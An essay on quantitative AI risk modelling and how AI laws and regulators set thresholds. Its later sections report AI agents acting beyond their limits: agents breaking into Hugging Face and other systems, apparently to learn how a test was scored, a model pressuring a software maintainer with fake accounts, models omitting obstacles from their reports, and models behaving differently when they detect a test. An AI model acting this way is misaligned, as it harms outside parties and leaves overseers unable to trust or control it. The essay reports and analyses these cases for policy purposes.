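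Criteria stated in words still have some advantages over a numerical limit. A limit would need estimates that competent parties could agree on to within a factor of about ten, and the gap between Fouchier's estimate and his critics' was six orders of magnitude larger than that. The applicant would also supply most of the inputs. A researcher who can choose to divide the estimated risk by 10 for training and by 100 for quarantine can meet almost any limit. Expert reviewers can at least reject claims about safeguards that they find implausible.

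The reviewers' own standards therefore matter, and they were still missing in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project on hold until the agency had its own rules. Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy allows 180. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates, still listed the projects as paused and advised researchers to wait for the guidance. The review body is supposed to write its own criteria and could adopt a numerical limit, but the policy doesn't call for one.

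## How quantitative models of AI risk are built

Most AI companies, like the reviewers of virus research, decide what is too dangerous without calculating a risk. Their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. For example, a company promises to add safeguards if tests show that an AI model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. These thresholds don't include a probability of harm, so nobody can tell from them whether the safeguards are enough.

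A few research groups have tried to estimate the missing probability. The most detailed models come from SaferAI, a non-profit, and cover people's use of AI for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

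### Nine kinds of attack

The SaferAI team classifies attacks by attacker, victim and type. It grades attackers on a five-step scale, from an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000 to the most capable state agencies. The team modelled nine of the 560 possible combinations, including email fraud by amateurs, ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment) on small and large firms, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by states.

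The team favoured attacks that were already common and dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic or in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference. The headline result should therefore carry less weight, since a team that selects scenarios where it expects AI to help will probably find that AI helps in most of them.

For each scenario, the expected yearly loss is

N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the damage from a success. Separating N from A matters because AI could draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster, and the remedies differ.

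P is the hardest term to estimate, so the team splits it into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. P is the product of the stages' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the stage before it succeeded, as in the event trees of reactor studies. If an attacker has two independent ways through a stage, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44.

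The team first estimates every factor for attackers without useful AI, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from the years before attackers used AI widely. A specialist then checks each model. To test this check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one person. The underlying data are poor because victims often don't disclose attacks and hardly anyone records failed ones.

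### From a test score to a change in risk

No records show how much an AI of a given ability raises an attacker's chances, so SaferAI asks experts to infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It used Cybench, which has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five.

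An expert then estimates how likely an attacker using an AI is to get through this stage, given the hardest task that the AI can do reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The estimates at the five levels of difficulty give a curve that relates benchmark score to risk. When a company releases a new AI model, an analyst can use its score to read the risk off the curve without gathering the experts again.

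The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For every question, each gave a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lay inside the range. They discussed their answers in a workshop led by "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, and then estimated again. A single scenario, ransomware against small firms, has ten factors, which at five levels of difficulty makes up to 50 estimates per expert in each round. (The team saved some effort by skipping factors that were already at least 85 per cent likely without AI.)

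The nine people estimated only that scenario. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 criminal groups each try to extort money from 20 small firms a year. An attempt must pass three stages, with success rates of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, so 10 per cent of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected loss is 100 × 20 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $20 million a year.

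An expert now imagines the same crime with the help of a particular AI. She thinks the first two stages would succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time and the third would not change, which raises P to 15 per cent. She gives these ranges:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI, lowest | With AI, best guess | With AI, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N × A) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
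| Chance of success (P) | 10% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Damage per success (D) | $100,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $250,000 |

Her best guesses multiply to $54 million. The expected loss is higher because each range extends further above her best guess than below it. A common formula for the average, which SaferAI uses for quantities such as attempts and damage, is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Using it for all three rows gives about 3,170 attempts, a 15.8 per cent chance of success and $135,000 per success. The expected loss is therefore about $68 million a year, 3.4 times the loss without AI.

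To get a range, a computer draws a random value for each factor from a curve fitted to the expert's answers, multiplies the three values and repeats this many thousands of times. Here, nine results in ten fall between about $37 million and $110 million. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $16 million and the three highest $313 million, but the factors would rarely all be at their lowest or highest together if they varied independently. With several experts, the computer picks one at random for each run and takes every value from that person, so the final range includes the experts' disagreement.

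### What SaferAI found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Expected losses from email fraud by amateurs rose most. For a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, expected losses were well above the late-2025 level. AI brought in more attackers in some scenarios and raised the success rate or the damage in others. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

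AI appeared to lower the risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated specialists argued that today's AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower an average. Suppose the baseline damage is $100,000, with a range from $50,000 to $1 million. By the formula above, the average is about $242,000. If the estimate with AI is $110,000, with a range from $80,000 to $150,000, the average is about $112,000. The best guess has risen by a tenth, but the expected damage has fallen by more than half because the narrower range leaves out rare, very large losses.

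On the one scenario that both people and simulated specialists estimated, their probabilities differed by 6 per cent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated values were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and some of the people's estimates of the total increase in risk were more than ten times as large. The other eight models, which used only simulated estimates, may therefore greatly underestimate the risk, unless the nine people overestimated it.

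The human experts weren't a reliable benchmark either. They disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The correlation between how far an expert's answers were from everyone else's and how wide their ranges were varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, although outlying answers might be expected to come with wide ranges.

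The inputs also went out of date quickly. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber abilities of leading AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The first rate implies nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. SaferAI's curve was meant to cope with this by extending to abilities that no AI had in 2025, but it stops at an AI that can do everything in the two benchmarks. The experts gave no answers beyond that point.

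### Searching for hazards nobody has listed

Whereas SaferAI starts from known attacks, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding harms that nobody has thought of, starting from the AI system. The assessor goes through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its "affordances" (what it can reach and act on, such as a web browser or a bank account), and traces the steps by which each could lead to harm. The assessor also works backwards, from a part of society that could suffer to the features of the system that would make this possible.

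Analysts could break a reactor into pumps and valves with known failure rates. Modern AI systems have no such parts, because training produces billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody can read off. Unlike a pump, an AI may also pursue a goal by a route its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask the assessor to choose a probability band spanning a factor of ten or so, rather than a precise probability, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A workbook then combines the bands into a report card.

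Murray and colleagues summarise the suggested calculation as the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that the misuse does harm. Suppose the three chances are 10 to 100 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent, and 0.1 to 1 per cent. The result then lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. An assessor could use that range to rule out a risk as low as one in a billion, but not to decide whether a safeguard that halves the risk is worth its cost.

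Murray and colleagues think the broader search produces a potentially overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method uses nine, which is manageable but leaves out most of the possible attacks.

Krystal Jackson and others separately propose a method for answering a regulator's question of whether a system has crossed a stated risk threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it, and includes defences as well as attacks. The difficulty is the number of probabilities it needs. A factor that depends on ten others, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination.

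### Forecasts of extinction

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity usually come from a much simpler procedure, in which researchers ask people for a number. The most careful exercise on record is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating such risks and trying to change one another's minds, with money for those who persuaded others. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give these results for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

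| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts thought the risk was 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. According to the organisers, few people changed their minds over months of argument. A later study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

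The tournament is four years old, and AI has changed a great deal since, so the figures are poor evidence of what the same forecasters would say now. They are still useful as evidence about the method, because the medians of the two groups differed by a factor of eight even though the forecasters were well informed and strongly encouraged to agree.

A few conditional estimates fall between this and the cyber models. In work described by Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti assumes that AI lets a given additional share of science undergraduates synthesise a complex virus, then estimates how much this would raise the chance of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic. The estimate still depends on judgement, but researchers can at least test the assumption in a laboratory.

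### Problems the modellers haven't solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the people who wrote it had built the methods under discussion, which makes their long list of weaknesses more credible but their belief that modelling is worth pursuing less credible.

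Reactor analysts can list most of the ways a plant may fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI. A model that covers only some of the routes to harm will tend to underestimate the total risk, and the workshop's participants thought that many current methods may produce lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that an AI is safe to release, which is what a regulator would usually want to know.

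The participants also agreed that benchmark scores are weak evidence of harm. A score shows that an ability exists, but a real attacker also needs a motive, a suitable victim and luck in getting past the victim's defences. Neither of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's models tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the scenarios require, so the experts had to infer it from skill at technical puzzles. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers have begun to use more realistic exercises, such as the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. The Decoder reports that a new version of Claude Mythos has already completed all of the institute's attack simulations, so these exercises can also stop distinguishing between the best models.

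Most models treat their factors as independent. This is rarely justified, because an AI that is unexpectedly good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the others. In the invented example above, assuming independence gave a range of $37 million to $110 million. If the three factors always rose and fell together, the range would be about $25 million to $163 million, and the expected loss would be somewhat higher. The true range would probably lie between these two. Estimating the correlations takes a lot of work, because ten factors have 45 pairs, and poor estimates might add more error than they remove.

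SaferAI's models also leave out how attackers and victims would respond to AI. If AI makes extortion more profitable, more criminals will take it up, but the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. They also assume that defences stay as they are, although victims would spend more on protection. Murray and colleagues defend the assumption of fixed defences on the ground that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, partly supports them. It concludes that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. Leaving out new attackers lowers the risk estimate and leaving out better defences raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

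SaferAI also assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI, despite its developer's safeguards. If safeguards kept half the groups in the example from getting any help, the expected loss would be about $44 million instead of $68 million. Leaving out the effect of safeguards is odd in a model meant to inform them, though SaferAI points out that users can still get around safeguards and that their effect would be easy to add.

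The deepest problem is checking the result, as with any estimate of a rare accident, because the catastrophes that AI risk models are supposed to help prevent have not happened. The participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. A researcher could set two groups of novices the same task, give only one group an AI, and compare the difference in their results with what the experts predicted. Such a trial tests only one step in the model, and only for the AI available at the time.

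The participants also recommended building several models on different assumptions. Two models' estimates of the yearly loss might differ tenfold and still give the same ranking of safeguards. Such agreement is weaker evidence if all the models rely on the same experts or the same language model. The participants were divided on using language models to simulate specialists, since the forecasts reflect the models' training text. They also thought it was circular to ask an AI how dangerous AI is.

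### Whether governments should act on the numbers

Advocates of quantitative models cite older industries as precedents. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that laws or regulations often require risk modelling in mature industries, following international standards, and that all five industries combine probabilities with requirements that a system must meet regardless of the odds. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a preset limit.

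An engineer can often show from a design that a part will withstand a certain load, but nobody can yet show from an AI's internal numbers that it will never do a certain thing. If firm requirements can't be verified this way, AI regulation has to rely more on probability estimates than aviation regulation does, and with much worse data.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI should carry no weight in public policy. They first argue that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it explains why. The explanation matters most when the restriction is burdensome and the burden falls unevenly, as it would if the government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. A probability can serve as that explanation only if there are good grounds for the estimate.

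An estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI could be based on records of similar events, a theory, or a forecaster's judgement. Insurers use records of similar events, but no recorded event resembles human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because physics and thousands of small impacts show how often large ones should arrive, but no comparable theory predicts how AI will develop or whether people will control it. That leaves a forecaster's judgement. People might reasonably trust it if the forecaster had a good record, but success in predicting elections is little evidence of skill in predicting extinction.

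It is also hard to tell from forecasters' track records whether they exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never reports less than 1 per cent. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 per cent confidence that someone who reports the true probabilities is better. The same method penalises underestimates without limit, giving an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to report the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who fear AI may be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

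SaferAI argues that even a poor estimate can be useful. When someone writes down every assumption, critics can say exactly which one they reject, whereas they can argue for years over whether an AI gives "meaningful" help. The team's preferred precedent is the Reactor Safety Study, whose ranking of dangers proved more useful than its probabilities.

For models of misuse, this answer is fairly strong. Cybercrime happens every day, so the half of the calculation that describes attacks without AI can use the records that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. The half that describes AI's effect still rests on judgement, but outsiders can inspect it step by step. Because the details are published, readers can already see two things that a single verdict that AI makes cyberattacks "significantly" worse would have hidden. People and simulated specialists disagree mainly about quantities, and the apparent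 fall in espionage risk may come from how the ranges were drawn.

Events can also show that such a model is wrong, if its predictions are far enough off. If it predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, something in it is wrong. A smaller rise would be hard to detect. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which tries to establish a baseline, gives the example of companies deciding whether to act when AI raises cybercrime by 10 per cent. Murray and colleagues cite total losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the true total could be $300 billion or $600 billion, a 10 per cent rise would go unnoticed.

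The reactor precedent is weaker support than SaferAI claims, because Rasmussen's team had equipment failure records to work from. SaferAI suggests using its results for "relative and directional analysis", such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. But the narrow ranges from the simulated specialists changed the direction of the result in two scenarios, so even the rankings need checking for the eight models without human estimates. A security team might reasonably use the ransomware model to choose where to look first, but a regulator would have trouble defending a decision to forbid an AI's release based on the model's dollar figure.

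For extinction and loss of control, the advocates' answer mostly fails. A forecaster who says "3 per cent" hasn't revealed any assumptions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the written reasons from the 2022 tournament contained no quantitative models and mostly resembled the speculation of ordinary people. Someone could break loss of control into stages and give each a probability. The list of stages might help in finding safeguards, but the probabilities would still be guesses. Murray and colleagues also note that these scenarios have no non-AI baseline to start from.

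Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is still too broad. A wide spread of estimates matters only if it crosses the point at which the decision would change, and that point depends on what the government is considering. Suppose a ban on releasing certain AI models made sense only above a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and a duty to report serious incidents made sense above 0.1 per cent. Both of the tournament's medians fall between these thresholds, so they would support the reporting duty but not the ban. If the forecasters share a bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, both medians may be wrong, but they would have to be too high by a factor of four or more to undermine the case for reporting. The reporting duty is also light enough that ordinary accidents and crime would probably justify it without any estimate of extinction risk.

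The ban is the harder case, and it's the one they had in mind. Governments have banned weapons before without estimating the probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues mention the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, which treat some dangers as intolerable instead of weighing them. But governments understood what those weapons did. Anyone who wants to ban a kind of AI on the same principle has to persuade people that its dangers are intolerable too, and an average of forecasters' guesses won't persuade them.

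## What AI laws and regulators have relied on so far

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all regulate the most capable AI models, and their laws contain many numbers. Some of the main numbers determine whether a law applies to a company or an AI model, and one defines how much harm counts as catastrophic. None of the main numbers is an estimated probability of harm.

| Number | Where it applies | Role | Apparent origin |
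|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations in training | EU | Trigger | Rough proxy for a model's abilities |
| 10²⁶ operations in training | California, New York, Illinois | Trigger | Same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
| $500 million in yearly revenue | California, New York, Illinois | Trigger for heavier duties | Legislators' judgement |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | California, New York, Illinois | Definition of a catastrophe | Legislators' judgement, copied from state to state |

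### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, any model with "high impact capabilities" falls into this category. A model is presumed to have them if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the extra duties apply.

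The danger does not change in any particular way between those two figures. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the figure as an initial threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold is meant to identify the leading models, regardless of how dangerous they are.

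Training computation is a practical trigger for regulation. Developers plan it in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so a company can know before training starts that the law will apply, whereas a model's abilities may become clear only after release.

The threshold becomes less reliable as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount they need halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations now will take 10²⁵ in two years, and the presumption will no longer cover it. The Act therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, though it was still 10²⁵ in the text in force in late July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of the model and its training data (listed at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

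### What the code of practice requires

Developers of these models can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that drafted its safety chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying duties on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

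A signatory must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. This comes closer to requiring a quantitative risk model than any other AI rule discussed here, but the estimate can be in words. The code's examples of acceptable estimates include a score such as "moderate", a probability of "unlikely" paired with a "high" impact, and numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros.

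The choice of format matters because readers can interpret the same word differently. If a company reports that a €10 billion disaster is "unlikely", a reader who takes this to mean a 1 per cent chance will calculate an expected loss of €100 million, while one who takes it to mean 20 per cent will calculate €2 billion.

The company decides in a separate step whether the risk is acceptable, using "risk tiers" that it sets itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, but adding risk estimates to them is optional. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin and hold back any model whose risk is not acceptable.

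The code allows a numerical decision rule but does not require one. Suppose a company's tier begins when an AI can guide a biology graduate through 60 per cent of the steps in making a dangerous virus, and its new model manages 30 per cent. The company also estimates a 1 per cent chance that someone will use the model in an attack within a year. If a better analysis raises this estimate to 3 per cent, the model stays in the same tier. The company must take the new estimate into account, and a careful one might delay the release, but it has to delay only if its criteria include a limit on probability.

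Probabilities are more prominent in the code's rules on timing. Companies must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and may give the forecast as a probability distribution. A company could therefore report a 70 per cent chance of reaching the next tier within a year and describe the danger at that tier as "moderate".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust it to suit a particular release. They can still revise their frameworks but must record how and why. The European Commission says a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the EU's AI Office, is supposed to make companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce could eventually agree on a common format for risk estimates.

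### Fifty people or a billion dollars

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. *California SB 53* (2025), which became law that September, was an attempt to enact those recommendations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

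It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a leading AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

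Legislators gave a number for the size of the harm but only the word "material" for its likelihood. A 10 per cent chance is surely material and a one-in-a-billion chance isn't, but the law gives no guidance on probabilities in between.

The definition also requires the losses to come from a "single incident", but SaferAI's models estimate total losses over a year. If criminals use AI in 2,000 attacks that each cost $1 million, the total is $2 billion, but no attack comes near the legal threshold. A 1 per cent yearly chance of one $5 billion attack has an expected cost of only $50 million, yet that attack could qualify. To apply the definition, an analyst needs the probability of very large single losses, for which there is the least data.

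California's legislative findings cite the experts' report and legislative hearings but mention no risk estimate. Nothing in them suggests that anyone calculated the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The definition has to separate disasters from ordinary accidents, and a threshold of 40 or 100 people might have done that equally well.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", using thresholds they choose themselves. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. If they assess risks from using their models internally, they must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. None of these assessments has to include a probability.

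The other two states drew on California's text. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a different bill, which applied only if training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Negotiations with the governor replaced much of it with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled in significant part on the other two. The three states therefore agree on 50 people and $1 billion because New York and Illinois copied California's judgement.

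The states differ more in how they check on companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. It also does not count falls in share prices toward the $1 billion threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and has good internal controls, so a company could pass with a framework that tolerates a high risk, provided it followed the framework.

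These laws may even discourage companies from publishing probabilities. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If its framework promises to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000, and its analysts later estimate one in 5,000, the attorney general has a clear case against it. A company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" would face much less legal risk.

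### What developers publish

Companies mostly compare test results with capability thresholds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes current practice as estimating what models can do rather than "actual risks".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as an earlier model on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a qualitative verdict on real break-ins by its Claude models. The models had behaved recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

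Some published results are rates. In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario many times and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

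An attack rate is a useful measurement, but it is only one factor in a risk. Suppose a model attacks in 5 per cent of test situations and one attack in 100 does serious damage. If users put the model in 1,000 similar situations a year, the expected number of serious incidents is 0.5. If they put it in 10, the expected number is 0.005. A laboratory can measure the attack rate before release, but the number of situations depends on what millions of customers do afterwards.

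Companies understandably prefer capability thresholds, since they can test abilities before release and outsiders can repeat the tests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends the state laws, arguing that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What moved governments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a faulty configuration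 had connected it to the internet.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that risks that were hypothetical when California passed its law have become "serious, documented concerns". The incidents cannot explain the California and New York laws, which came earlier. Illinois's governor signed his state's law before METR or Anthropic had published their findings. The reasons he gave, as quoted by MeriTalk, were that AI was becoming more powerful and that the federal government was unwilling to act.

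On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Both deadlines concern organisation and procedure rather than a level of risk.

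The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the summer's break-ins helped bring about the accord. Congressional elections were also five weeks away, and AI's abilities were growing quickly. The link between break-ins and government action is clearer in California and Australia. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Information Age reported the same month that Australia was planning tougher rules after an OpenAI agent breached a government health insurance portal.

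None of this required estimating a probability, because the incidents had already happened. The existing models would not have helped much either, because all nine of SaferAI's scenarios involve people using AI to attack someone. In these incidents, the agents broke in without anyone asking them to attack a real target.

Behrens and Özcan point out in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that in older industries, too, formal limits on risk often came only after an accident that got public attention. The United States, for example, passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed.

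The incidents also fit poorly into existing laws. They apparently killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers an AI that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", so somebody must again judge a probability.

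### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Anthropic had shown American lawmakers a draft federal law. The draft keeps the familiar harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but gives them a stronger role. Independent evaluators would assess companies and their models. If the evaluators found a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that escapes control, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

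The harm level would then be part of the test for government action, as well as defining what companies must assess. A judge would have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough, which might create some demand for estimates.

Much would depend on the word "imminent", which concerns time as much as probability. Suppose an AI gives terrorists a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a successful attack in the next five years. That is an alarming risk, but the chance in any one week is only about 0.04 per cent. A company's lawyers could argue that no attack was imminent until somebody was preparing one.

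Critics said the proposal would let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. This is a little unfair, because California's legislators had already adopted the number. The critics have a stronger case that the proposal would benefit the companies, because the draft would also override some state requirements and bar other federal agencies from suspending a model under the framework.

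### The search for a decisive estimate

No published government decision on AI seems to have depended on a quantitative estimate of risk. The closest candidates are findings from Britain's AI Security Institute, such as that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every few months. That is a forecast of capability rather than risk, and no known rule would have been different if the doubling time had been twice as long.

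A risk estimate could have determined a decision without the public knowing. Companies send their reports to the EU's AI Office in confidence, and the three states exempt companies' assessments of internal risks from public records laws. A company might also have cancelled a model after estimating that its risk was too high, and never disclosed it.

The laws may supply some of the missing data. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. They see California's law as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. From January 2027, the state must publish yearly summaries of the serious incidents it has reviewed. Incident counts would give risk modelers a record to start from, though the summaries will be anonymous and may cover too few cases to reveal a trend.

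### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Some researchers want governments to create a need for estimates by setting explicit risk thresholds. AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, argues that defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. It suggests that tiers could depend on the expected harm from an AI system, with specific safeguards for each tier. Behrens and Özcan add that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. (They describe America's core damage benchmark as a requirement, which it has never been.)

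The main objection is that no model can determine how much risk is acceptable. That depends on who gains from AI, who could be hurt, and whether those people had a say. A patient waiting for a new drug and a person living near a possible target might accept the same risk estimate but choose very different limits. On this view, a numerical threshold makes a political choice look scientific.

Advocates can answer that someone already decides how much risk to accept. Under the European code and the state laws, that is largely the developer, whose capability thresholds imply an unstated tolerance for risk. If a legislature set the number, it would at least be public, and voters could object to it. This is a good argument about who should decide, but the legislature would still have several other choices to make.

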